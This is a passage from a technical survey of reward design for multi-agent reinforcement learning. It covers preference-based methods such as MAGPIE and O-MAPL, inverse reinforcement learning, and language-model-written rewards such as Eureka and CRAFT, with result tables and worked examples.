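| Recordings | Experts | Experts with one weaker agent | Weaker teams | Random teams | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts only** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.36 | −28.97 |
| **Random play added** | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35.26 | −18.80 |
| **Single deviators added** | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 221.80 | −18.80 |
| **Most varied** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.89 | −18.89 |

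The score of 3.36 is surprisingly low, given that every recording behind it showed expert cooks. Copying their actions would probably have worked far better, so the learned reward is probably at fault. Expert runs differ only slightly, and often in ways that don't matter, so the model learns little when the teacher compares them. Random play gives only a crude contrast, because a model can tell it from expert play without learning which of the experts' actions matter. A run with one expert and one weaker cook gives a finer contrast.

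These results varied between training runs. The standard deviation was 55 with random play added, which was larger than the average, and 3.5 with the most varied data. A second learning algorithm produced the same order in Overcooked, with returns of 1.14, 50.32, 215.01 and 239.34. A third scored 16.59 on the most varied data and zero on the rest.

Results on the other tasks give less support for using single deviators. In Reference, all the improvement came from random play alone. In Spread, where agents must cover several landmarks without colliding, the four datasets gave almost the same return. In Tag, where three chasers pursue an escapee with a fixed policy, success depends on precise movement, and the share of expert recordings mattered more than variety.

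Pessimism was essential in some tasks. Without it, the return in Overcooked fell to zero even with the most varied data, and the return in Tag fell from 28.88 to 4.11. The learned reward was evidently safe to use only near the recorded behaviour. Smoothing raised the return in Reference from −21.86 to −18.89 and also helped in Spread, but returns in Overcooked and Tag were slightly higher without it.

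The method also performed poorly with larger teams. With four agents in Spread, the dataset with single deviators gave a return of −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for random play. With seven agents, it gave −25.5, which was worse than the −23.6 for random play.

A learned reward can be useful without matching the true reward at each step. In Overcooked, the reward model trained on expert data alone matched the true step-by-step rewards most closely, yet it produced some of the worst-performing agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents for cooking a dish and rewarding them for serving it give almost the same total, because every finished order includes both, although the rewards come at different moments.

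### Dividing one judgement among several agents

A teacher's choice between two team runs does not show which agents deserve the credit. Kou and colleagues give the example of an agent that did better in the rejected run, even though the preferred run was better overall. Suppose three agents contribute 3, 3 and 0 in run A, and 1, 1 and 2 in run B. The teacher prefers A because its total is 6, compared with 4 for B. If a reward model averages the agents' scores, training it on this preference will push it towards rewarding what the third agent did in A, even though that agent did better in B.

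More comparisons can correct this mistake only if the third agent's behaviour varies separately from the others'. Recordings with a single weaker agent provide this variation, which may be another reason they helped in Overcooked. Kou and colleagues address the mistake by also asking for a separate judgement of each agent.

*Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents MAPT, which learns how much weight to give each agent and each step. It uses a series of Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to capture the dependencies between steps of a run and between agents' actions. The total reward is a weighted sum over agents and steps, so a decisive action can count for more than routine ones without anyone labelling it.

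Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements on cooperative tasks and learned rewards that closely resemble those written by experts. However, Kou and colleagues plotted MAPT's predictions against the true reward on one StarCraft task and found that it failed to reconstruct the reward. This suggests that the learned weights are not always reliable, but it is not a refutation, because Kou and colleagues showed only one task and were presenting a rival method.

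O-MAPL does without a separate reward model. It relies on a relation between the reward and the values that the agents need to learn anyway:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking joint action a in state s, and V(s′) is the value of the state that follows. If Q(s, a) is 10, V(s′) is 9.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for the action is about 0.6. Bui and colleagues substitute the right-hand side for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit Q directly to the teacher's choices.

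To divide the result among the agents, Bui and colleagues write Q as a weighted sum of one function per agent. A network sets the weights, which can change with the situation but are never negative. VDN is the special case in which every weight is 1. They avoid a nonlinear combination like QMIX's because it would lose a mathematical property that keeps training stable, and because such networks tend to overfit small datasets. Finally, each agent learns to copy its recorded actions, giving more weight to those that belonged to a valuable joint action.

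The tests of O-MAPL covered 19 StarCraft tasks, with about 2,000 comparisons per task. The teacher preferred whichever run came from the better set of recordings, for example an expert run over a mediocre one. These are the averages over all 19 tasks:

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1% |
| The same method with every weight set to 1 | 32.5% |
| Copying the preferred runs | 25.8% |
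| Learning a reward model first, then training on it | 24.4% |
| Each agent learning independently | 22.8% |

Most of O-MAPL's advantage over the two-step method remains when all the weights are equal, so it seems to come from skipping the reward model. Learning how to divide the credit added only 2.6 points. The two-step method did no better on average than copying the preferred runs, which is a strong baseline here because the teacher's choices already identify the recordings from better players.

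*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025), by the same researchers, applies the idea to teams that keep acting while they learn but receive a score only at the end of each episode. Their method, IMAP, compares pairs of episodes and prefers the one with the higher final score. It fits the agents' value functions to these preferences, then uses those functions to compute a reward for each agent, rᵢ = qᵢ − γvᵢ′, where qᵢ is the value of the agent's action and vᵢ′ is the value of its next state. The team reward is a weighted sum of these rewards, plus a constant.

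In StarCraft battles between ten Protoss units on each side, a team trained directly on the final score won none of its games. Learning a separate reward model first raised the win rate to 21.4 per cent, and IMAP reached 33.6 per cent. When Bui and colleagues gave all agents the same team-level signal instead of individual ones, IMAP still won 31.7 per cent. The difference was about as small for the other two races, where IMAP won 38.2 and 27.8 per cent with individual signals and 36.2 and 26.2 per cent with the shared one. As with O-MAPL, dividing the credit among agents helped a little, but most of the improvement came from other parts of the method.

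Like VDN, the weighted sum adds up separate contributions, so it can be wrong in cases such as the two-machine line. IMAP's comparisons come from a written score, so it still needs a written objective and is closer to the repairs in the previous section.

Bui and colleagues prove that IMAP's implied reward eventually gives every run its true total plus a constant, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The proof assumes that the data contain every pair of runs many times and that the teacher's choices vary according to the Bradley-Terry formula. (Mu and colleagues have a related guarantee for rewards learned agent by agent, whose equilibria approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.) The rule used in the experiments always picks the run with the higher score, so its choices convey only a ranking. That should do little harm when an episode ends in a win or a loss, because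 any reward that puts winning above losing favours the policy that wins most often. IMAP's tests on simulated robots use continuous scores, where a reward that ranks runs correctly could still favour a policy with a lower average true score.

### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

When a skilled team already does the job, researchers can learn the reward from recordings of that team instead of from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that would explain the recorded behaviour. With several agents, researchers often assume that the team is playing a Nash equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines the solution as an inverse Nash equilibrium, a set of payoff functions under which the observed policies are an equilibrium.

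Many different rewards meet that definition. Suppose an observer sees both machines in the two-machine line always running fast. All three of these reward functions explain this behavior.

| Joint action | True reward | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both slow** | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| **Only second fast** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Only first fast** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both fast** | 10 | 0 | 10 |

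The first alternative explains any behaviour, since nothing the machines do matters. Under the second, running both machines slow would be ten times better, but neither machine can bring that about by changing its own speed alone, so running fast is still an equilibrium. If one expert controlled both machines, its choice to run them fast would rule out the second alternative. A team's equilibrium shows only that no agent could improve the result by changing its own behaviour alone. In the phone factory, a change by one agent can reach only 6 of the 26 other combinations of speeds.

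*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations identify even a single agent's reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes to the reward for behaviour that never occurs. Shaping rewards are therefore impossible to detect afterwards for the same reason that they are safe to add. The result also assumes that the rules for how actions change the environment stay fixed. If those rules change, two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well may lead to different behaviour. In a team, upgrading one type of agent changes the environment for all the others, and this is when a designer might most want to reuse an inferred reward.

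Occasional mistakes by the demonstrators make the reward easier to infer. If players choose better actions more often but not always, the frequencies of their choices give information about how much better those actions are, much as a teacher's inconsistent choices do in the Bradley-Terry model. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which such behaviour by two opponents determines a unique reward. When those conditions fail, more than one reward fits the behaviour.

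Conditions are necessary because observed behavior can provide too little information to determine every payoff. Two players with three actions each reveal only four independent frequencies in any one situation, but there are nine payoffs to find. The researcher has to reduce the number of unknowns, for instance by assuming that payoffs are a weighted sum of a few known features. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes such an assumption and also estimates how strongly the players respond to their payoffs. It has to fix the overall size of the feature weights in advance, because the players would behave exactly the same if their payoffs were twice as large and they responded half as strongly.

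Both results concern games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed teams usually have goals that partly overlap, and *MA-UITD* (2026) notes that rewards in such general games are not uniquely identifiable without further assumptions. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with this by studying the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. *MA-UITD* looks for one reward per agent that is compatible with the demonstrations, and checks whether those rewards make the demonstrated actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do. In the two-machine line, this check would reject the reward that is always zero but accept the one that gives 100 for running slow.

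Demonstrations of worse behaviour might help narrow down the reward, whereas more demonstrations of the same equilibrium would not. For single agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that the set of rewards that fit the data shrinks as the data include more suboptimal demonstrators.

Imitating the team directly, without inferring a reward, has a similar problem. A copied policy is reliable only in situations the experts encountered. If one agent departs from the recorded behaviour, it can lead the others into situations for which they have no example, and their poor responses may benefit the agent that departed. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that a guarantee for imitation depends on how well the recordings cover such departures by a single agent, even if the learner knows exactly how the environment works. This matters less when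 one designer controls every agent, because no agent will depart for its own gain, but a fault can still lead the team into situations the recordings don't cover.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) suggests adding suboptimal runs to the expert recordings. For a factory, these could come from days when one machine was running badly and the other two had to adjust.

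## Learning a separate reward for each role

A teacher who compares two recordings of a whole team has to give one answer that covers every agent. Mu and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably for a mixed team. They expect overload and mistakes when, for example, a teacher has to weigh the work of attackers, defenders and supporters at once in an online battle game. They would rather have the teacher judge one role at a time, so that a separate reward can be learned from each set of judgements.

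A teacher can judge a single agent by comparing it with its teammates in the same recording, or by comparing its behavior in two different recordings. The choice matters a good deal when the agents have different jobs.

### Comparing agents with each other

*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) compares agents with their teammates. It also compares whole runs, and a language model supplies the judgements. According to Kou and colleagues, the method ranks the agents' actions at every step, which requires 2T × N(N − 1)/2 pairwise labels for two recordings of T steps with N agents. Ten agents and 20 steps give 1,800 labels, although a model that ranks all ten agents at once only has to answer 40 questions. Kang and colleagues report large improvements in StarCraft battles where rewards are rare. In a squad of identical soldiers, it makes sense to ask who contributed most, and the answer shows the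 other soldiers what to do.

When roles differ, asking a judge which agent contributed more may not help an agent learn its own role. In Speaker-Listener, one agent names a landmark and the other travels to it. Suppose a judge values the speaker's contribution at 1 for a poor message and 2 for a good one, and the listener's at 5 for a poor route and 6 for a good one. The judge then prefers the listener in every recording, so no number of these comparisons would reveal which message was better. Comparing the speaker's two messages with each other would reveal this in a single comparison.

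Mu and colleagues call direct comparisons between unlike agents "either meaningless or misleading". "Meaningless" seems too strong for a team with a common goal, because a judge could compare a speaker and a listener by asking how much worse the team would have done without each one. But this comparison mostly shows which job matters more, while training requires information about how to do each job better. If the agents also have different goals, as explorers and guards do, the judge has no common scale for comparing them.

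Kou and colleagues mostly avoid the problem. Their teacher compares each agent's behaviour in one recording with its own behaviour in the other, so ten agents need ten labels, plus one for the team. Their method, AMADPO, learns a score for each agent from these labels. It then moves the agents' policies towards the preferred recording and away from the rejected one, without training on a learned reward. Agents with higher scores get more weight in the preferred recording and less in the rejected one, so the policies move away mainly from what the weaker agents did. When the weights were not reversed for the rejected recording, the average return on one StarCraft task fell from 9.46 to 6.82.

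The weights reintroduce a comparison between teammates. Each agent's weight is proportional to e^(score), so a soldier with a score of 2 and a medic with a score of 1 get 73 and 27 per cent of the weight. In the simplest version of the model, which averages the agents' scores, adding 2 to every medic's score would fit the labels equally well, because both recordings in each comparison contain the same medics. But the soldier and medic would then get 27 and 73 per cent. The labels therefore don't determine how much weight unlike agents should get relative to each other. In practice, on two tasks with mixed units, simpler networks gave many poor agents more than an equal share, while the Transformer design from Zhu and colleagues' MAPT separated good agents from poor ones reasonably well.

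AMADPO's results show how much information agent-level labels can contain. Kou and colleagues built 24 sets of StarCraft recordings in which policies of different quality controlled different members of a team. In 19 of them, AMADPO achieved a higher average return than ICQ, an established algorithm that learned from the true team reward, though often by a small margin. This advantage is less surprising because the script that wrote the agent-level labels had access to which policy controlled each agent. The team reward does not reveal this, and a human judge would have to work it out from the recording.

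### A fleet of boats

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared team-level and agent-level labels in a simulation where five unmanned boats defend an island against five faster attackers. For agent-level labels, the teacher marks each defender in an episode as good or poor, and every pairing of a good boat with a poor one counts as a comparison that the good boat won. An episode with three good boats and two poor ones gives six comparisons, while an episode in which every boat is marked good gives none.

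They tried three requirements separately: boats should stay inside a designated circle, not cross each other's paths dangerously, and take on one attacker each. The table shows how often the reward model predicted the preferences correctly.

| Requirement | Team-level labels | Agent-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in the circle** | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **Avoid crossing paths** | 80.6% | 99.3% |
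| **One attacker each** | 84.0% | 94.7% |

Team-level labels were good enough for the circle requirement, which each boat can meet or break by itself. The other two requirements depend on how the boats move relative to one another, and a label for the whole team does not show which boat was at fault. Part of the difference may come from the number of comparisons. Each reward model learned from 10,000 episodes, and agent-level labelling can get several comparisons from one episode, while team-level labelling needs two episodes for each comparison.

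Kim and colleagues then took boats that had already learned to defend the island and trained them further on the original reward plus λ times the learned reward.

| Requirement | Island defended, before → after | Requirement met, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in the circle** | 85.3% → 84.7% | 67.7% → 72.4% |
| **Avoid crossing paths** | 85.3% → 89.5% | 38.6% → 45.0% |
| **One attacker each** | 85.3% → 88.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% |

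The boats met each requirement somewhat more often, and for two of the three they also defended the island better. The researchers left the team-level reward models out of this stage because their accuracy was poor, so the experiment does not measure how much the extra accuracy improved the boats' behaviour.

Success at the main task depended heavily on the weight λ. Success stayed fairly stable for values up to 5 but fell to 0 per cent at 25 and above, both for the circle and for the one-attacker rule. With the heavy weight on the circle, the boats kept getting better at staying inside it while every defence failed. The reward model for the circle was 99.9 per cent accurate, so the failure came from the weight given to that reward. Kim and colleagues searched for a value of λ that balanced the two aims, which is the same kind of tuning that makes written rewards laborious.

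A script written by ChatGPT produced all the labels and later measured how well the boats met each requirement. The study aims to capture the intuition of experienced operators, but it shows that a reward model can recover a programmed rule. The results suggest that a teacher's occasional mistakes would do limited harm, since flipping a tenth of the labels lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 percentage points. The defenders were all of one kind, so comparing them with each other was reasonable, but the results provide little evidence about a mixed fleet.

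### One teacher and one reward model per agent

Mu and colleagues' own method, MAGPIE, gives each agent a separate teacher, which evaluates how well the agent fills its role, works with the others and contributes to the team's goal. MAGPIE drops the original reward and never compares one agent with another.

Training alternates between acting and judging. The agents act and the algorithm stores what happened. Every 500 iterations, it draws 300 pairs of short segments for each agent from the stored experience, and that agent's teacher says which segment is better or that neither is. Each agent has a small neural network as its reward model, which the algorithm fits to the teacher's answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The learned team reward is the sum

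r̂(s, A) = r̂₁(s, A) + r̂₂(s, A) + … + r̂ₙ(s, A)

where s is the state and A the joint action. QMIX then trains the team on r̂ as if it were an ordinary team reward. Whenever the reward models change, the algorithm recalculates the rewards in its stored experience, so old recordings remain useful.

Each reward model scores one role, but it takes the whole state and all the agents' actions as input. In the phone factory, the model for surface mounting can learn to give running fast a high reward when assembly has room in its buffer and a low one when it doesn't. In Spread, where agents have to cover several landmarks, each agent's learned reward was highest near landmarks that no other agent occupied.

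The training loss includes a regulariser that penalises cases where an agent's teacher prefers one segment but the summed reward favours the other. The penalty is 0.02 times the difference between the two segments' sums. Suppose surface mounting's teacher prefers segment A to segment B, but the three agents' learned returns sum to 7 in A (5, 1 and 1) and 9 in B (3, 4 and 2). The penalty is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Training can reduce the penalty by adjusting surface mounting's reward model until the sum favours A, but this doesn't change the teachers' preferences. If assembly's teacher prefers B, the sum can agree with only one of the two teachers.

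### What the theorems assume and prove

MAGPIE's convergence proofs depend mainly on two of its seven assumptions. Under Assumption 4, if one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that agent's teacher prefers the new behaviour exactly when it raises the team's expected return under the true reward.

This is a lot to expect of a specialist. An expert on surface mounting would have to approve when the machine slows down because assembly has fallen behind, and disapprove when it slows down for no good reason. The teacher judges one agent by the whole team's return, so somebody still has to understand the team's objective. The assumption also requires each recording to be a reliable sign of the average result, but new tasks reach the phone line at random, so a better policy can look worse in a particular recording.

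Assumption 7 limits the harm that agents do to one another. When an agent makes a change its own teacher prefers, the others' local returns may fall, but by less in total than the agent's own return rises. If surface mounting gains 3, assembly and testing together may lose 2 but not 4. (This presupposes that the separate rewards use the same unit.)

Theorem 1 concerns an idealised procedure that goes through the agents in turn, tries every alternative policy for each while the others stay fixed, and adopts an alternative whenever that agent's teacher prefers it. It stops when no teacher prefers any change. By Assumption 4, every adopted change raises the team's return, so the procedure never revisits a joint policy. The proof assumes a finite number of joint policies, so the procedure must eventually stop. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's return by changing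 its policy alone. The theorem requires infinitely long recordings, and Mu and colleagues present the procedure as a conceptual framework that would be impractical to run.

Theorem 2 shows that if the reward models match the teachers' preferences perfectly, a joint policy π* that earns the highest possible return under the summed reward is an equilibrium under the true team reward. Suppose π* were not an equilibrium. Then some agent could raise the true return if it alone changed its policy. Its teacher would prefer the change (Assumption 4), so its local return would rise, and so would the sum of all local returns (Assumption 7). This is impossible because π* already has the highest possible sum.

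Theorem 4 allows for imperfect reward models. If each one is within ε_r of the reward it is meant to learn, up to scaling and a constant, then at an equilibrium under the learned sum no agent can gain more than

ε = 2nε_r / (1 − γ)

by changing alone. With three agents, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, ε is 6. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so reducing ε to 0.6 would take about a hundred times as many. The theorem measures this gain against the sum of the teachers' underlying rewards, and the other assumptions are still needed to connect that sum to what the designer wanted.

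In an appendix, the researchers also prove that training reaches the best policy for the learned reward. They replace QMIX's network with a plain sum of individual values and assume that the best values can be written as such a sum. This assumption fails for the two-machine line.

### Getting stuck one agent at a time

All three theorems guarantee a Nash equilibrium or something close to one, which can be a poor result for a team. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 0 if they choose differently.

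| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **First agent chooses B** | 0 | 7 |

If both agents start on B, the first agent's teacher rejects a switch to A because the team would drop from 7 to 0. The second agent's teacher does the same, so the procedure in Theorem 1 stops at 7. If the first agent starts on A and the second on B, the result depends on who changes first. The team ends at 7 if the first agent moves to B, and at 10 if the second moves to A. A procedure that always begins with the first agent ends at 7 from two of the four starting points.

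A teacher who compared a recording of both agents on A with one of both on B would see at once that A was better. MAGPIE's teachers can receive such a pair, because the algorithm draws segments from everything the team has done. But Assumption 4 covers only changes by one agent, so it does not determine how the teachers would answer. Theorem 2 does not rule out the joint choice of B, because it guarantees only an equilibrium, and that choice is one too.

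### How long the recordings have to be

A short recording can end before the consequences of a choice appear. Corollary 1 gives a length that is enough for Theorem 1's procedure. If any two segments differ in discounted return by at least δ, and no reward is larger in size than r_max, the segment length H should satisfy

H ≥ log_γ( δ(1 − γ) / (2 r_max) )

If γ = 0.99 and δ = r_max = 1, the expression in brackets is 0.005 and H is about 527 steps. Mu and colleagues used segments of 3 to 20 steps, and a whole episode on the phone line lasts only 250 steps.

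Choosing segments that differ more would not close the gap. For 20-step segments, the formula requires a difference in return of about 164, but when every reward lies between −1 and 1, two such segments can differ by at most 36. With this discount factor, segments shorter than 69 steps can never differ enough.

Mu and colleagues reply that their practical method does not depend on any fixed segment length. Its guarantees come from Theorems 2 and 4, which require reward models that match the teachers' preferences, however long the recordings are. That is right, but when recordings are short, the method relies more on the teachers and on Assumption 4. If surface mounting runs fast for five steps into a half-empty buffer, the buffer may overflow after the recording ends, and a teacher who sees only those five steps would have to foresee it.

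In experiments, MAGPIE reached similar final results with every segment length tested. On the phone line, longer segments made learning slightly faster, as the theory suggests.

### How MAGPIE performed

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three small benchmark tasks, Spread, Speaker-Listener and Reference, and on their phone factory. Every teacher was a hand-written rule. In Spread, each agent's rule scored its distance from the landmarks and penalised collisions. In Speaker-Listener, one rule scored whether the speaker's message matched the target, and the other scored how close the listener came to the landmark it had been told about. The phone-line rules combined output with the overflow penalties described earlier. For each rule, the program totalled the scores within each of two segments and labelled the segment with the higher total as preferred.

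The researchers mainly compared MAGPIE with QMIX trained on the true reward, whose performance they treat as an upper limit. Averaged over five training runs, MAGPIE came close to QMIX on all four tasks. In Spread, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly and ended marginally lower, and in Speaker-Listener the two learning curves nearly coincided. MAGPIE also stayed close to QMIX in Spread as the team grew from three agents to six. MATD3, another algorithm that used the true reward, did worse than MAGPIE on some tasks.

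Speaker-Listener is the clearest test of unlike agents in this set, but MAGPIE's reward rules made the task easier. Under the true reward, the speaker and listener have to learn by trial and error which message stands for which landmark. MAGPIE's rule for the speaker already rewarded it for sending the right message.

Mu and colleagues also compared MAGPIE with Zhu and colleagues' MAPT and with a method that learns a single reward model for the team. Both rival methods learn from judgements of the whole team, and MAGPIE beat them on both Spread and the phone line. The strength of this evidence for judging one role at a time depends on how the team-level labels were made. When the individual teachers disagreed about a pair of segments, the researchers gave the two rival methods a random label, to imitate an overloaded human judge.

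Random labels discard a lot of information. Suppose segment A scores 3 points higher than the other segment under one rule, 2 points higher under a second and 0.1 lower under a third. A team-level judge who added up the scores would choose A by a wide margin, but the simulated judge chooses at random. If three teachers' preferences were independent and each was equally likely to favour either segment, they would all agree only a quarter of the time, and the other three quarters of the labels would be random. The real share of random labels was probably smaller, because the rules' criteria partly overlap. The experiment therefore shows that MAGPIE does better than a judge who guesses whenever roles conflict, but no people took part, so it didn't test whether people guess in such cases.

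Mu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method in Spread. Learning failed without the preference-based reward models, and it was also essential to collect new judgements during training and recalculate old rewards. Removing the regulariser changed little, apart from some instability late in training. They explain that their rules already took the team's objective into account, so Assumption 7 rarely failed.

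Multiplying the agents' rewards instead of adding them did not work, but this is weak evidence for adding them, because a product can fall when an agent improves. If two agents have rewards of −2 and −3, the product is 6, but it drops to 3 if the first agent's reward rises to −1.

### The case for judging the joint result

By contrast, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, train teams of language models from comparisons of complete joint results, which they consider natural for agents that share a goal. They argue that many tasks don't divide into meaningful parts, and that even when a task does, good work on each part may not add up to a good whole.

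In one of their tasks, two agents plan a trip without seeing each other's work. One chooses transport and accommodation, and the other chooses meals and attractions. A judge of accommodation might rate a comfortable hotel highly even if it leaves too little money for dinner. A separate teacher for each agent could account for this only by looking at the whole itinerary, which would make its job much the same as judging the team.

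If judging whole teams becomes harder as teams grow, adding an agent should reduce the benefit of training. Liu and colleagues tried this on trip planning and on a tool-use task where agents choose which software functions to call. The scores below are for the version of their method that first fits a reward model to the comparisons.

| Task and team | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
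| **Tool use, two agents** | 12.8 | 22.7 | 9.9 |
| **Tool use, three agents** | 17.5 | 18.4 | 0.9 |
| **Trip planning, two agents** | 66.2 | 70.5 | 4.3 |
| **Trip planning, three agents** | 63.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |

Adding a third agent removed most of the gain in tool use. Liu and colleagues attribute this to harder credit assignment and to the reward model having to learn from longer records with no more comparisons than before. In trip planning, adding a third agent more than doubled the gain.

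Team-level judgement did better in the team with more distinct roles, which counts against the argument that mixed teams need separate judges. The tool-use agents all had the same instructions, while the third trip planner came from splitting the activities role into dining and sightseeing. However, this is only one pair of tasks, and the annotator in this method compares the two results by their score, so it cannot be overloaded in the way Mu and colleagues worry about.

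Bui and colleagues' IMAP, described earlier, is a compromise because it infers a signal for each agent from comparisons of whole episodes. Those individual signals added little to its win rate in StarCraft, so at least in those battles, a team can apparently get most of the benefit of preference learning without them.

Liu and colleagues also object to the effort required, calling it "impractical" to collect a preference for every agent or every turn. MAGPIE adds very little computing time. Training on the phone line took 37.36 hours both with MAGPIE and with plain QMIX, but the preferences came instantly from a hand-written rule. If three human teachers each judged 300 pairs at ten seconds per pair, their 900 judgements would take two and a half hours per round, and MAGPIE requires a new round every 500 iterations.

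## Letting language models write or judge the reward

A language model can compare recordings in place of a person or a hand-written rule, as in Kang and colleagues' DPM. It can also score each agent's actions directly or write the reward function from a description of the task.

### The case against hand-written rewards

Su and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards for multi-agent coordination are becoming obsolete. The designer would state the objective in ordinary language, a language model would turn it into reward code, and the agents would train with that code as usual.

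They claim that a written instruction keeps meaning that a weighted sum loses. An instruction to minimise collisions while maximising throughput applies to 2 robots or 20, in a warehouse or a hospital, whereas hand-tuned weights may suit only one of these settings. They also claim that objectives can adapt, because a model can compare the agents' behaviour with the instruction and rewrite the reward if the agents exploit it. Finally, they claim that people can read the objective, so a manager who can't program can check and approve it.

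The last claim has a gap. The agents train on the code, so a manager who approves the sentence has not checked the reward.

Su and colleagues list five limits of their approach. Generating rewards is slow and expensive. They estimate that a GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents, which rules out a call at every step. A model can also write a reward that looks plausible but is wrong or unsafe. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous. Demonstrations have mostly involved 2 to 10 agents, and the field has no standard tests for objectives stated in language.

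The paper proposes five experiments but reports no results for them. The first four would compare model-written rewards with expert ones, reuse one instruction in several domains, change the team or the objective during training, and increase the team from 2 to 50 agents. In the fifth, 60 people would try to predict and correct agents' behaviour from either the reward code or the plain-language instruction. The paper's argument therefore depends on other people's work, most of which was first developed for single agents.

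### How a model writes a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Their method runs in a loop:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the position of a fingertip.
2. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions as short programs, each of which also reports the value of its separate terms.
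3. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each candidate. A fitness function, which people have supplied in advance, scores how well each trained agent does the real task.
4. The model gets back the best candidate, with a record of how its terms and the fitness score changed during training.
5. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the loop repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks and reported better results than expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of the tasks. In their breakdown, GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. That total of 24 out of 29 is 83 per cent, so the headline figure seems to include ties.

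These were single-agent tasks. Twenty of them used two robot hands, but one controller moved both, so credit never had to be divided between learners. The designer also had to supply the fitness function, which in the two-handed tasks recorded only whether the robot had succeeded. That measure is easy to state but hard to learn from. Eureka automated the intermediate rewards that guide an agent towards success, but people still defined success.

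Text2Reward, another early method, also wrote rewards as code but let people watch the trained agent and ask for changes. Su and colleagues cite success rates above 94 per cent on new movement tasks.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the loop more efficient in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. Their method, CARD, prompts the model for one reward per round over two rounds of revision. Before training on a revised reward, CARD applies it to stored runs and checks that successful runs receive more reward per step than failed ones. If they don't, CARD skips the training and prompts the model for another revision.

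The check uses the average reward per step because successful runs often end early. A successful run of 20 steps at 0.5 each earns 10, while a failed run of 100 steps at 0.2 each earns 20, so comparing totals would wrongly reject the reward function. CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot tasks.

This check is arithmetic on runs that the simulator has already marked as successes or failures, which is why CARD can do without a person in the loop. Su and colleagues instead describe the check as a language model judging whether the behaviour fits the objective, and they use CARD to support their claim about adaptation.

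### Rewards written for several agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied the loop to teams. In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model write the reward for a swarm of identical robots that spread out to fill a shape. A robot earns 1 if it is inside the shape, is clear of its neighbours and has no unoccupied space left to explore, and 0 otherwise. This reward needs no weights, but it gives no credit for meeting only some of the conditions. The model therefore also wrote a simple starting policy for the robots to imitate, which made training far more efficient.

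In *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of robots learned three tasks. Two four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate, one robot had to steady a seesaw while another climbed it, and two arms had to lift a pot without tilting it. A language model divided each task into stages and wrote a team reward for each. A second model, which can read images, decided whether the robots had mastered the stage and suggested changes if they had not.

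At one stage the arms failed to lift the pot by the required 5 centimetres. The second model judged the lifting term too weak compared with the balancing term. The revised reward used the pot's height instead of the height squared, raised the lifting weight from 80 to 200 and cut the balancing weight from 2 to 1. The arms then lifted the pot. A human engineer might have made the same changes. Removing the square probably mattered most, since the square of 0.05 metres is 0.0025.

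These are the success rates, averaged over the best three of five attempts:

| Training | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator's own reward** | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% |
| **Eureka** | 83.3% | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| **CRAFT's final reward without stages** | 15.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| **CRAFT** | 78.3% | 59.3% | 94.7% |

Model-written rewards did much better than the reward that came with the simulator. CRAFT's success depended heavily on the stages, since the same final reward worked poorly without them (third row). Eureka had only nine training runs per search here, compared with 80 in its original form.

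The model that judged the robots recognised seven of the 12 successes among 35 final attempts. It never approved a failure, which matters more because rejecting a good policy only leads to extra training.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) reports a less favourable result. In its Overcooked kitchen, a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, but the game's default intermediate rewards give 5 for picking up any cooked soup. Chefs trained on those rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

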